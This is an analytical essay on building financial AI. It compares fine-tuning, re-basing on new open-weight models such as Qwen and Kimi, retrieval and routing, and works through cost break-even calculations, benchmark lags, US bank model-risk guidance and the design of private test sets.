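Developers who start from an open-weight model can now finish much faster. The most detailed account, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues), describes two models that the information company Thomson Reuters adapted from Alibaba's Qwen models for legal, tax and news work.

| | BloombergGPT | Thomson-1.0-Large | Thomson-1.0-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.6-35B |
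| Development time | About 8 months from last data to paper | 3 months | Within the same 3 months |
| Processor hours | 651,000 (Nvidia A100) | 88,000 (Nvidia B200) | 35,207 (Nvidia B200) |
| Training operations | 2.4 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Computing cost | $2.67 million (Liu and colleagues) | Under $450,000 | About $180,000 at the same hourly rate |

I calculated one figure in the last row by applying Thomson-1.0-Large's cost, which works out at about $5.10 per processor hour, to the smaller model.

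The adaptations did not greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Thomson-1.0-Small took an estimated 70 per cent as many operations as BloombergGPT, and Thomson-1.0-Large took about twice as many. By these estimates, each B200 did roughly 13 times as much work per hour as one of Bloomberg's older A100s, which explains most of the fall in processor hours. Frontier laboratories also benefit from better chips, so needing fewer processor hours does not by itself help a specialised developer keep up.

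A newcomer should also expect to need more than three months. Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters put total development costs, including staff, experts and outside partners, at about $40 million. Most of that went on reusable research, engineering and experiments over a much longer period. The final training run for the large model accounted for about 1 per cent of the total.

The smaller model is a good test of how much such a cycle improves a model, because Thomson Reuters evaluated it and its base in the same way. The scores come from the model's download page, *Thomson-1.0-Small*.

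| Test group | Qwen3.6-35B | Thomson-1.0-Small | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 72.7 | 75.2 | +2.5 |
| – Queries written by lawyers | 82.6 | 90.2 | +7.6 |
| – Stanford LegalBench | 80.3 | 79.9 | −0.4 |
| Tax average | 77.3 | 82.6 | +5.3 |
| Coding | 39.8 | 37.4 | −2.4 |
| All tests | 71.7 | 74.6 | +2.9 |

The 2.5-point gain in law is modest and uneven. The lawyers' queries are Thomson Reuters' own test, and the training data included queries that experts had written to show how practitioners use AI. There was no gain on LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal tasks. The larger model gained about twice as much, rising from 73.3 to 78.4 in law and from 73.0 to 78.5 overall. Chen and colleagues say that this makes up for as much as seven months of general progress, judged by which frontier models the larger model overtook. But the tests were weighted towards law, and the larger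 model trailed several of those frontier models by a wide margin in coding.

A new base model can bring a similar gain without specialised training. Joshua8 AI, a site that tests models on local machines, scored Qwen3.5-35B at 76.1 per cent on LegalBench and its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B, at 79.8. The newer model was scored after a fix to its prompt, which may account for some of the 3.7-point gain. Still, one ordinary Alibaba release seems to have raised the LegalBench score more than Thomson Reuters' adaptation did.

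### Harvey's two base models

Harvey trained two different base models within months of each other. In June 2026 it adapted GLM-5.1, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in April. The adaptation raised the share of grading criteria the model met on Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark from 85.3 to 91.3 per cent, according to *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* (Morano, 2026). On 20 August Harvey introduced Tenet, post-trained from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Harvey calls Tenet its first post-trained open-weight model, so the June version was presumably an experiment.

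Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3. Plushcap's summary of the post gives 19.7 per cent for Tenet and 10.8 per cent for Kimi K3. These scores are low because a task counts only if the model meets every criterion. If a task has 50 criteria and a model meets each one independently 95 per cent of the time, it would complete about 8 per cent of such tasks (0.95⁵⁰). At 98 per cent, it would complete 36 per cent. A small improvement in reliability can therefore double the score, so the change in ability is probably smaller than "almost twice as many" suggests.

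The same strictness exaggerates the difference between base models. On a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K2.6 completed no tasks and its successor, K3, completed 26.7 per cent, according to Kimi's website. That put K3 in first place, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 14.2 per cent, before Harvey had done any training on it. The set-up differed from Harvey's, so the scores of 26.7 and 10.8 per cent are not comparable. A firm that had adapted K2.6 in the spring would have needed a very large gain from its own data just to match the unadapted K3.

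### Re-basing

The usual response is re-basing, which means repeating the adaptation on each new open-weight model. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) says in *How we built Thomson* that the company has changed Thomson's underlying model "many times" and will keep doing so as open-weight models improve. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* quotes Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, as saying that nothing "necessarily ties us to Qwen". The team has already applied much the same process to two generations of Qwen to build the two Thomson models.

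For a bank with a model that sorts company filings, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the work | When a new base model arrives |
|---|---|
| Documents with cleared usage rights | Keep them and add recent ones |
| Expert labels and marking criteria | Keep them, but check that the experts still agree with them |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Keep most. Some bad answers show mistakes the new model no longer makes |
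| Private tests | Keep them and replace questions that every model now gets right |
| Mixture of training data | Adjust it, because each base model forgets different things |
| Training runs | Repeat them |
| Safety and compliance checks | Repeat them |

The parts that carry over from one version of Qwen to the next are mostly the expensive ones. Thomson Reuters had senior lawyers write marking criteria full-time for months, paid lawyers for thousands of hours of comparing answers, and built 20 internal tests with more than 11,000 items. It also chose 200 billion tokens of training text from a pool of 19 trillion. Rerunning the large model's final training every quarter would cost under $1.8 million a year in computing, though staff time and failed experiments would add to that.

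The third row of the table needs the most care. Developers often take the bad answer in each pair from the model they are training, so the pairs reflect that model's weaknesses. A pair that teaches the model to divide by last year's revenue, not this year's, does little for a new base model that never makes that mistake. Chen and colleagues also used data meant to restore knowledge that earlier training stages had weakened, and a new base model may lose different knowledge.

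A firm could instead keep training its own model. Chen and colleagues write that later generations can increasingly start from their own earlier versions, which preserves what the model has already learned and makes the firm less dependent on Alibaba. But the firm would then miss the general improvements in Qwen's next release. The smaller Thomson model's gains in law were about as large as the gain from one Qwen generation, so I expect moving to each new base model to work better for as long as open-weight models keep improving at this rate. Kardos-Nyheim's plan to keep changing the underlying model suggests that the company agrees for now.

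### How far behind the base models are

Re-basing can bring a specialised model only as close to the frontier as the best open-weight model. In its latest general estimate, from May, Epoch AI found that the strongest open-weight models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Its estimate the previous October was about three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar gap of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

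How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, measured in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. There is no estimate for finance. On Harvey's legal test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 was briefly ahead of the closed models.

More recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. When the article was published on 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a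 better open-weight model appears. At their launches, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175.

A firm's own development time adds to the lag. Suppose a bank started adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release and took three months, as Thomson Reuters did. The finished model would appear on 4 February 2027, and a closed model would have reached the same general ability 156 days earlier. Its financial training would have to make up for about five months of general progress on the tasks the bank cares about. If the same process took one month, the gap would be 94 days. Shortening development would therefore help the bank as much as an equal reduction in the lag of open-weight models.

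A month matters more when the frontier is moving quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. There is no sign of a slowdown. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, below Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model listed in April, scored 159.

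Progress in pre-training may even be speeding up. Cotra and Denain measured a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pre-training loss. This is evidence against one reason Chen and colleagues give for considering open weights a safe starting point, which is that large-scale pre-training no longer brings large improvements. The measurement covers only one company, and how much a lower loss improves finance scores is unknown. But if other laboratories see the same acceleration, the advantage of a closed model over an older open base could grow even while the lag in months stays the same.

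### How long would Bridgewater's lead last?

Bridgewater's results allow a rough calculation of how long a specialised model might stay ahead. Its trained model led GPT-5.5 by 6.5 points, 84.7 per cent against 78.2. If general models improve at a steady rate on the same tasks, then:

time until overtaken = lead / weekly gain of the general models

Suppose GPT gained 2.4 points in the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus gained 0.8 points over 16 weeks. These are rough inputs because the gains do not appear in the text of Thinking Machines' write-up.

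- At GPT's pace: 2.4 / 7 = 0.34 points a week, and 6.5 / 0.34 = about 19 weeks
- At Opus's pace: 0.8 / 16 = 0.05 points a week, and 6.5 / 0.05 = 130 weeks

The lead would last a little over four months or two and a half years, depending on how fast general models improve. At the faster pace, a general model would have caught up in early September 2026. The study ends with GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether one did.

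Neither figure is a forecast, mainly because each comes from a single pair of models. GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2, released 12 weeks earlier. If "marginally" means half a point, GPT gained 2.9 points in the 19 weeks after GPT-5.2. At that rate the same lead would last about 43 weeks, so starting from GPT-5.2 more than doubles the estimate.

If the test had 1,000 documents, chance could also move the difference between two models' scores by up to about 3.7 points either way, though less if both models make many of the same mistakes. GPT's true gain could then be anywhere from below zero to about 6 points. If it were 6 points, the lead would disappear in under eight weeks.

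Linear progress is also a doubtful assumption, because gains usually get harder as a score nears its ceiling. If each GPT release removed the same share of the remaining errors, catching up would take about 24 weeks, not 19. Scores jump with each release, so a single release could erase the lead in a day. Bridgewater can also retrain on a better base model in the meantime, which would raise the score that general models have to match.

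The lower estimate depends only on the fastest laboratory. If GPT or Gemini reached the same level in four months, it would not matter to Bridgewater that Opus needed two and a half years. This is a reason to take the lower estimate more seriously, although it also means selecting the laboratory with the luckiest result.

### Whether general progress reaches private tasks

The best objection to all such estimates is that progress on public tests may not carry over to a firm's private work. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for building their own tests. Published answers can end up in later models' training data, and public tests have to be easy for everyone to repeat, so they leave out much of the messy work professionals do, such as drafting under a real client's constraints.

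Bridgewater's tasks fit this argument to some extent. GPT-5.4 scored 2.4 points above GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.1 points above GPT-5.4. These gains are almost equal, although the uncertainty on each score is larger than either gain. Yet moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 barely changed accuracy on Bridgewater's documents.

Results differ on private tests of more ordinary analysis. Vals AI, an independent testing firm, keeps the questions in its finance agent test private. Vocolife's *GPT-5.5*, a short audio summary, reports that GPT-5.5 led the test's second version in May 2026 with about 52 per cent. By 29 October, Gemini 4 Argon was first with 65.4 per cent, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026). The top score therefore rose about 13 points in roughly half a year, on questions that the laboratories could not simply have copied from the web. At that rate, a finance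 model 6.5 points ahead of the best general model in May would have lost its lead in about three months.

The difference probably comes from what the tasks require. Vals AI's test covers the core work of a financial analyst, such as finding figures in filings and using them in calculations. Laboratories building general models train for these skills because customers in every industry want them. Bridgewater's lead is more likely to last where the answer depends on a firm's own preferences or conventions, because a better general model helps less there. Kardos-Nyheim makes a related argument for Thomson, that general capability will become abundant while answers a professional can check and rely on will stay scarce. That may be right, but Thomson sells such answers, and frontier laboratories also have customers who want reliable ones.

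A firm can measure how quickly general models improve on its own work by running each new one on a private test on the day of release and keeping the scores. After four or five releases, it would have a much better estimate of the weekly gain than the Bridgewater calculation gives from two pairs of models, and it would know whether it has to re-base its model within weeks or can wait a year.

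## When to prompt, retrieve or train in building financial AI

Whether a firm should train a specialised model depends on what a general model lacks when it gets the firm's work wrong. The general model may lack a fact, a document, a procedure or judgement, and training makes sense mainly when it lacks judgement.

| What is missing | Example | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | This morning's yield on a bond | A licensed data feed that the model can query |
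| A document | The manufacturer's latest annual report, or the bank's own credit file | Retrieval |
| A procedure | How the bank removes one-off costs from profit | Written instructions, a template, a calculator or code |
| A judgement | Which news articles a macroeconomic investor would want to read | Instructions and worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuning |

A firm can usually find out why a model's answer is wrong by supplying one missing thing at a time. Suppose a model gives the wrong profit margin for a manufacturer. An analyst pastes the right page of the annual report into the prompt and asks again. If the answer is now correct, the firm needs better search. If the model uses the right figures but doesn't add back a restructuring charge, as the firm's analysts always do, the prompt needs to state that rule. Training makes more sense when the analysts agree on which answers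 are better but can't write down why. *Fin-RATE* (2026) applies part of this test to 17 models on questions about SEC filings, once with the correct passages supplied and once with a search system choosing them.

### Why prices and new filings belong in the input

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but prices change every second and companies report every quarter. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects models' answers about earnings per share, a company's profit divided by its number of shares. The test gave each model only the name of a large US company and a quarter, and accepted any answer within 5 cents or 10 per cent of the true figure, whichever was larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87 per cent of the time for results published before its financial knowledge began to decline, and 31 per cent for results published after the decline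 had levelled off. An older model with no knowledge of either period also did worse on the later questions, which explains about 9 points of the 56-point fall. Even 87 per cent, with that much tolerance, is far too low for figures that a bank intends to publish.

Fine-tuning on the new documents is a poor way to fill the gap. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events it could not have known of, then tested it with exam-style questions about them. It answered 11 per cent correctly. When the same model was trained to write in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, another model identified the tone 96 per cent of the time. In nearly 4,000 further experiments on Gemini models, question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did, but numbers were still harder to teach than other facts.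 The models were also bad at using newly learned facts in the middle of a chain of reasoning, which is where an analyst would need them.

*FinTradeBench* (2026) favors retrieval partly because people can audit the evidence. Retrieval also lets a firm control access, because the search system can check whether a user is allowed to read a file before passing it to the model. A model trained on the file has no such check, so a bank that trained one model on all its confidential deals could not safely let everyone use it.

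*Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (2026) gives one example of an input for this kind of work. For an Apple earnings headline of 30 April 2020, the model receives the headline, a summary of the share prices available before the decision, and five selected pieces of evidence, including the filing Apple made that day. The model's weights stay fixed. This input supplies everything recent that the model needs in live use, but look-ahead bias remains in a back-test.

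### How laboratories package general models for finance

Frontier laboratories now sell much of this equipment with the model. On 10 September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) announced a product that combines the general model GPT-6 Astra with company data from Daloopa, PitchBook and Crunchbase and news from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group. OpenAI hosts and indexes the data itself, so a banker can trace a figure to the table or passage it came from. A firm can also publish its own Excel, Word and PowerPoint templates for the model to follow. In the terms of the table above, the data supply facts and documents, and the templates supply procedures.

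Banks need clearance from OpenAI to use ChatGPT for Financial Services, and they can connect their existing Bloomberg or FactSet subscriptions to it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026). About 50 connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI hopes the service will become the industry's "canonical product" (Wheatley, *OpenAI targets Wall Street bankers with a new version of ChatGPT*, 2026).

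Anthropic released its equivalent on 5 May, according to Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes ten agent templates for jobs such as building pitchbooks (the presentations bankers use to win clients), reviewing earnings and closing the monthly accounts. Each template combines written instructions for the task, connections to data, and additional models that the main one can call on for part of the work. Firms can rewrite the instructions to match their own modelling conventions and approval rules. A log records every tool call for compliance staff.

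These products began as general models, but the laboratories also train them on finance. Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, said the company had invested in reinforcement learning on finance topics, without client data, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents*. OpenAI plans to post-train its models to find and interpret the data it now hosts. So a bank that fine-tunes a small model on ordinary analyst work is competing with laboratories that apply the same technique to much stronger models.

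Progress on that kind of work has been quick. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, an earlier announcement, reported 55.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Vals AI's finance agent test, and the May page reported 64.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Both figures presumably come from the first version of the test, since the top score on the second version in May was about 52 per cent, by GPT-5.5. Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models, so newer training doesn't account for all of the nine-point gain.

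Neither product includes an individual firm's private judgement about what matters. OpenAI says its work with Morgan Stanley and Evercore, the two banks that helped design the product, will inform post-training. OpenAI does not train on customers' business data by default, but a bank that helps a laboratory with its finance product is improving a tool its competitors can buy.

### Experiments that compare retrieval with fine-tuning

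The cleanest recent comparison on financial questions comes from a competition entry, *Sheffield NLP at FinCausal 2026* (Alqarni, Stevenson and Laksito, 2026). The task was to answer questions about causes and effects in company reports by copying the exact words from a passage. The team used the general model GPT-4.1-mini in four ways: with instructions alone, with similar solved examples retrieved into the prompt, after fine-tuning on 3,200 solved examples, and with both fine-tuning and retrieved examples. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference. The other score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of the answers on a separate test.

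| Set-up | English, exact match (%) | English, rating | Spanish, exact match (%) | Spanish, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 35.3 | 4.46 | 2.5 | 4.30 |
| Best retrieved examples | 75.5 | 4.65 | 50.8 | 4.50 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.0 | 4.74 | 85.5 | 4.79 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieved examples | 88.8 | 4.81 | 86.3 | 4.80 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved exact match the most, and adding retrieval after it gained almost nothing (three more matches out of 400 in each language). Judging by the ratings, though, little of the improvement was in understanding. In Spanish, the untrained model matched the reference only 2.5 per cent of the time and was still rated 4.30 out of 5, so most of its answers must have been right in substance but a few words too long or too short. Training mainly taught the model where the annotators begin and end an answer, which is worth paying for if a program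 has to process the output but hardly worth it if a person will read it.

Retrieval here fetched worked examples, because the relevant passage was already in the question. Retrieval does much better when the model has to find the passage. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on BMW's car manuals and fault reports, and retrieval gave better answers at a lower total cost. With retrieval, open-weight models also matched the more expensive GPT-4o. The set-up somewhat favoured retrieval, because GPT-4o had written each question from a single passage, so finding that passage was nearly enough to answer it, and the cost estimates spread the price of training over only seven days. The documents are also about cars rather than companies, though a fault report full of part numbers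 has something in common with a financial filing.

In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), an agent that searches repeatedly and writes small programs for its calculations correctly answered 76.8 per cent of FinQA's questions about tables in filings. FinQANet, a small model built earlier for the dataset, scored 61.2 per cent. The agent's language model had no financial fine-tuning, but it was also much newer than FinQANet, so the 15.6-point lead doesn't measure the value of retrieval alone.

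A better general model and better search can each bring larger gains than fine-tuning usually does. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) used 999 expert-checked questions about the accounts of 24 large banks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered 79.0 per cent of them correctly, compared with 44.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Adding context to each stored passage and using a stronger search model raised nDCG from 32.2 to 71.0 per cent. nDCG measures whether the most relevant passages come near the top of the search results.

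Some firms may do best to fine-tune the search step and leave the answering model alone:

- Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *FinAgentBench*, trained OpenAI's o4-mini by reinforcement learning to choose where to look for an answer. Its nDCG rose from 0.758 to 0.808 at picking the right type of filing, but only from 0.345 to 0.371 at picking the right passage within one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.419 on passages without any training, although on a different sample of questions.
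- *AccurateRAG* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a search model raised accuracy on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company reports, from 38.7 to 42 per cent. That is a gain of five questions.
- Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering*, trained a model to score whole pages before the system searches within them, and report strong gains.

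A search model is small and cheap to train, and the firm can keep it after replacing the model that writes the answers. But the gains from training one have been uneven so far, and finding the right passage in a long filing remains hard even after training.

### When training pays for itself

Even when training works, the firm has to recover its cost. Suppose that training, labels and upkeep cost $300,000 and that a call to a frontier model costs 2 cents. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that the trained model is 13.8 times cheaper to run, as Bridgewater's was.

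break-even = 300,000 / (0.02 − 0.02 / 13.8) = 300,000 / 0.01855 ≈ 16.2 million tasks

A fund that filters 44,000 documents a day would recover the cost of training a model in a year, while a bank that writes 100 credit memos a day would need more than 400 years. Training to save money therefore makes sense only for short, repetitive tasks done in very large numbers.

The calculation also assumes that the trained model lasts. If the firm re-bases it every year, it pays for the training runs and checks again each time. The table shows the firm's gain or loss after three years if re-basing in each of the second and third years costs nothing, $100,000 (also an invented figure) or the full $300,000.

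| Tasks per year | No re-basing | $100,000 per re-basing | $300,000 per re-basing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | −$22,000 | −$222,000 | −$622,000 |
| 10 million | +$257,000 | +$57,000 | −$343,000 |
| 20 million | +$813,000 | +$613,000 | +$213,000 |

At 5 million tasks a year, the saving is about $93,000, which is less than the cost of one cheap re-basing, so the firm never recovers its money. If the price of a frontier call dropped to 1 cent and the trained model's cost stayed the same, a firm with 10 million tasks would save about $86,000 a year, which would no longer cover re-basing.

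It may also be better to compare the trained model with an untrained open-weight model of the same size than with a frontier model. The trained model is cheaper than the frontier model because it is smaller, and the untrained one costs just as little to run. Training makes the saving possible only if the small model is not good enough without it, as was true of Bridgewater's base model.

Mistakes usually matter more than the price of a call. Sturm and colleagues add the cost of people to the cost of the model:

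cost per solved task = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

G is the cost of one model answer, V the cost of a person checking it, H the cost of a person doing the task instead, S the share of answers that are right, and R the probability that the user retries after a wrong one. They set V at 10 cents and H at $1. If nobody retries, R is zero and the formula becomes G + V + H(1 − S). With Bridgewater's accuracy figures and the invented call price, that gives:

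- Frontier model: 0.020 + 0.10 + 1 × 0.218 = $0.338
- Trained model: 0.001 + 0.10 + 1 × 0.153 = $0.254

The trained model now saves 8.4 cents a task, and the break-even falls to about 3.6 million tasks. Of the 8.4 cents, 6.5 come from making fewer mistakes and less than 2 from cheaper calls. The same calculation would favor a new frontier model that was two points more accurate than the trained one, because the extra accuracy would be worth more than the trained model's saving on calls. Poor accuracy can make automation more expensive than doing the work by hand. On BMW's fault reports, an unadapted model cost $1.43 per solved question, compared with $1 for a person working alone.

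### Routing work between models

A firm can use several models and route each request to the cheapest one likely to handle it well. A small tuned model might label headlines and extract company names, while a frontier model writes the analysis of an unusual merger.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, built such a system after working with a financial firm that spent over $200,000 a month on language models, although more than 70 per cent of its requests were routine. The system has four models, ranging from a small classifier that costs 1 cent per thousand requests to GPT-4 Turbo at $8. Its results depended on how open-ended the task was. Extracting names from SEC filings cost 82 per cent less than using GPT-4 Turbo for everything, and F1 barely changed (93.8 against 94.2). Summarising filings cost 47 per cent less, but human judges preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summary in 24 per cent of comparisons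 and the routed system's in 11 per cent, and rated the rest equal.

The system first predicts which model a request needs. After the model answers, a second step checks how unsure it was:

uncertainty = average over the answer's tokens of (1 − the token's probability)

For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, the uncertainty is (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.12. If the limit for that task is 0.10, the request moves up to the next model. Guo and colleagues set each limit using 500 examples with known answers, aiming for the system to accept poor answers on at most 5 per cent of requests. The actual rate was 4.2 per cent but rose to 8.1 per cent when the subject matter changed, so a firm would have to reset the limits when its documents change.

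A request that the tuned model passes to the frontier model costs more than one sent there directly, because the firm pays for both answers. In the break-even example, if the tuned model passes on 20 per cent of its tasks, the average cost is 0.14 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.54 cents, still 73 per cent below the frontier price, and the break-even point rises from 16.2 to about 20.6 million tasks. The greater danger is a check that accepts bad answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that a lenient check produces the same savings as an accurate one, but not the same quality. The firm therefore can't tell from its bill alone whether routing works.

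### Confidentiality, supervisors and suppliers

Banks hold information that could move share prices if it leaked, and they must often stop one department from learning what another knows. OpenAI's product addresses this with encryption, controls on how long it keeps data, logs for compliance staff and separate workspaces for separate teams. Firms that use it must still rely on the supplier's contractual and technical promises, so some will prefer to run an open-weight model, with or without financial training, on their own machines.

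On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. The letter containing the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency that supervises national banks and one of the three behind the change, describes the new approach as risk-based. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

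The guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. On a plain reading, it seems to cover a small classifier that can only output "relevant" or "irrelevant", but not a tuned Qwen model that does the same job by writing one of those words. However, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative tools remain subject to the general expectations on risk management and governance, and the agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI.

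In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for inspecting banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It covers testing, documentation, privacy, outside suppliers and independent challenge of a bank's own conclusions. Newsroom America describes it as a resource for examiners, not a new set of demands on banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, received their own playbook in September. Banks should therefore expect to explain the data and tests behind models they train, and to answer questions about the suppliers of models they buy.

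Buying also makes the firm dependent on that supplier. OpenAI will add newer models to its finance product as it releases them, so the firm may have to repeat its checks. The firm can fairly easily move written instructions, documents and connections built on an open standard to another laboratory, but not a model fine-tuned through a laboratory's own service, because it never receives the weights.

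Firms that train open-weight models may end up relying on a Chinese developer, because many of the strongest base models are Chinese, including those that Bridgewater, Thomson Reuters and Harvey used. Running such a model on the firm's own machines is much less of a confidentiality risk than using a service hosted in China, because no data has to go to the developer. But the model may have learned slanted answers about Chinese companies or politics, later versions may come with a different licence or no public weights, and a client or government may object to the model's origin. A firm can test for slanted answers and keep a copy of the exact weights and licence. It should also keep its labels in a form that works with any base model, so that it can move to an American or European one if it has to.

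### Building a private test set before choosing

Public scores are a poor guide to how well a model will do a firm's own work, so a firm should build its own test before it commits to a supplier or a training run. The test should use real tasks in roughly the proportions they occur, with extra examples of rare cases where a mistake would be expensive.

Test documents should be newer than the models' knowledge, which can extend past the cut-off date a laboratory states. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the cut-off for GPT-5.6 Sol, but FinCutBench, which tests models on 200 new financial facts for each month, found that the model's knowledge did not fall to its low level until June. GPT-6 Astra has a stated cut-off of 30 April, and its knowledge also reached its low level in June. On economic and policy news, the knowledge of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not fall to its low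 level until August. A firm testing these models now should use public documents from September or later. Internal documents can be older if they have never left the firm.

At least two experts should label every item separately and then settle their disagreements, as the finance professionals did for FinAgentBench. How often they agree before that discussion gives a rough idea of the best score a model could reach. Experts should label even the items on which all the models agree, because models can share a mistake.

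The number of items depends on how small a difference the firm wants to detect. When two models answer the same questions, the margin of error on the gap between them is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of items and d is the share that exactly one of the two models gets right. If d is 20 per cent, 200 items give a margin of 6.2 points, which is barely enough to confirm a lead like Bridgewater's. With 1,000 items, the margin is 2.8 points. If two experts each labelled all 1,000 items at two minutes per item, they would need about 67 hours in total, a small cost compared with a $300,000 training project.

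The firm should split the items into one set for improving prompts and training and another that nobody uses until the final comparison. It should also choose the scoring method and the pass mark in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to lower the pass mark after seeing the results. A scoring method based on exact wording, like the one in the FinCausal competition, would reject many answers that an analyst would accept.

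The firm should then test the candidates in order of build cost: a frontier model with a carefully written prompt, the same model with retrieved documents and worked examples, and a cheap open-weight model with the same documents and examples. If one passes at an acceptable cost, the firm can use it and keep the labels. If none does, the labelled items outside the final test can form the start of a training set.
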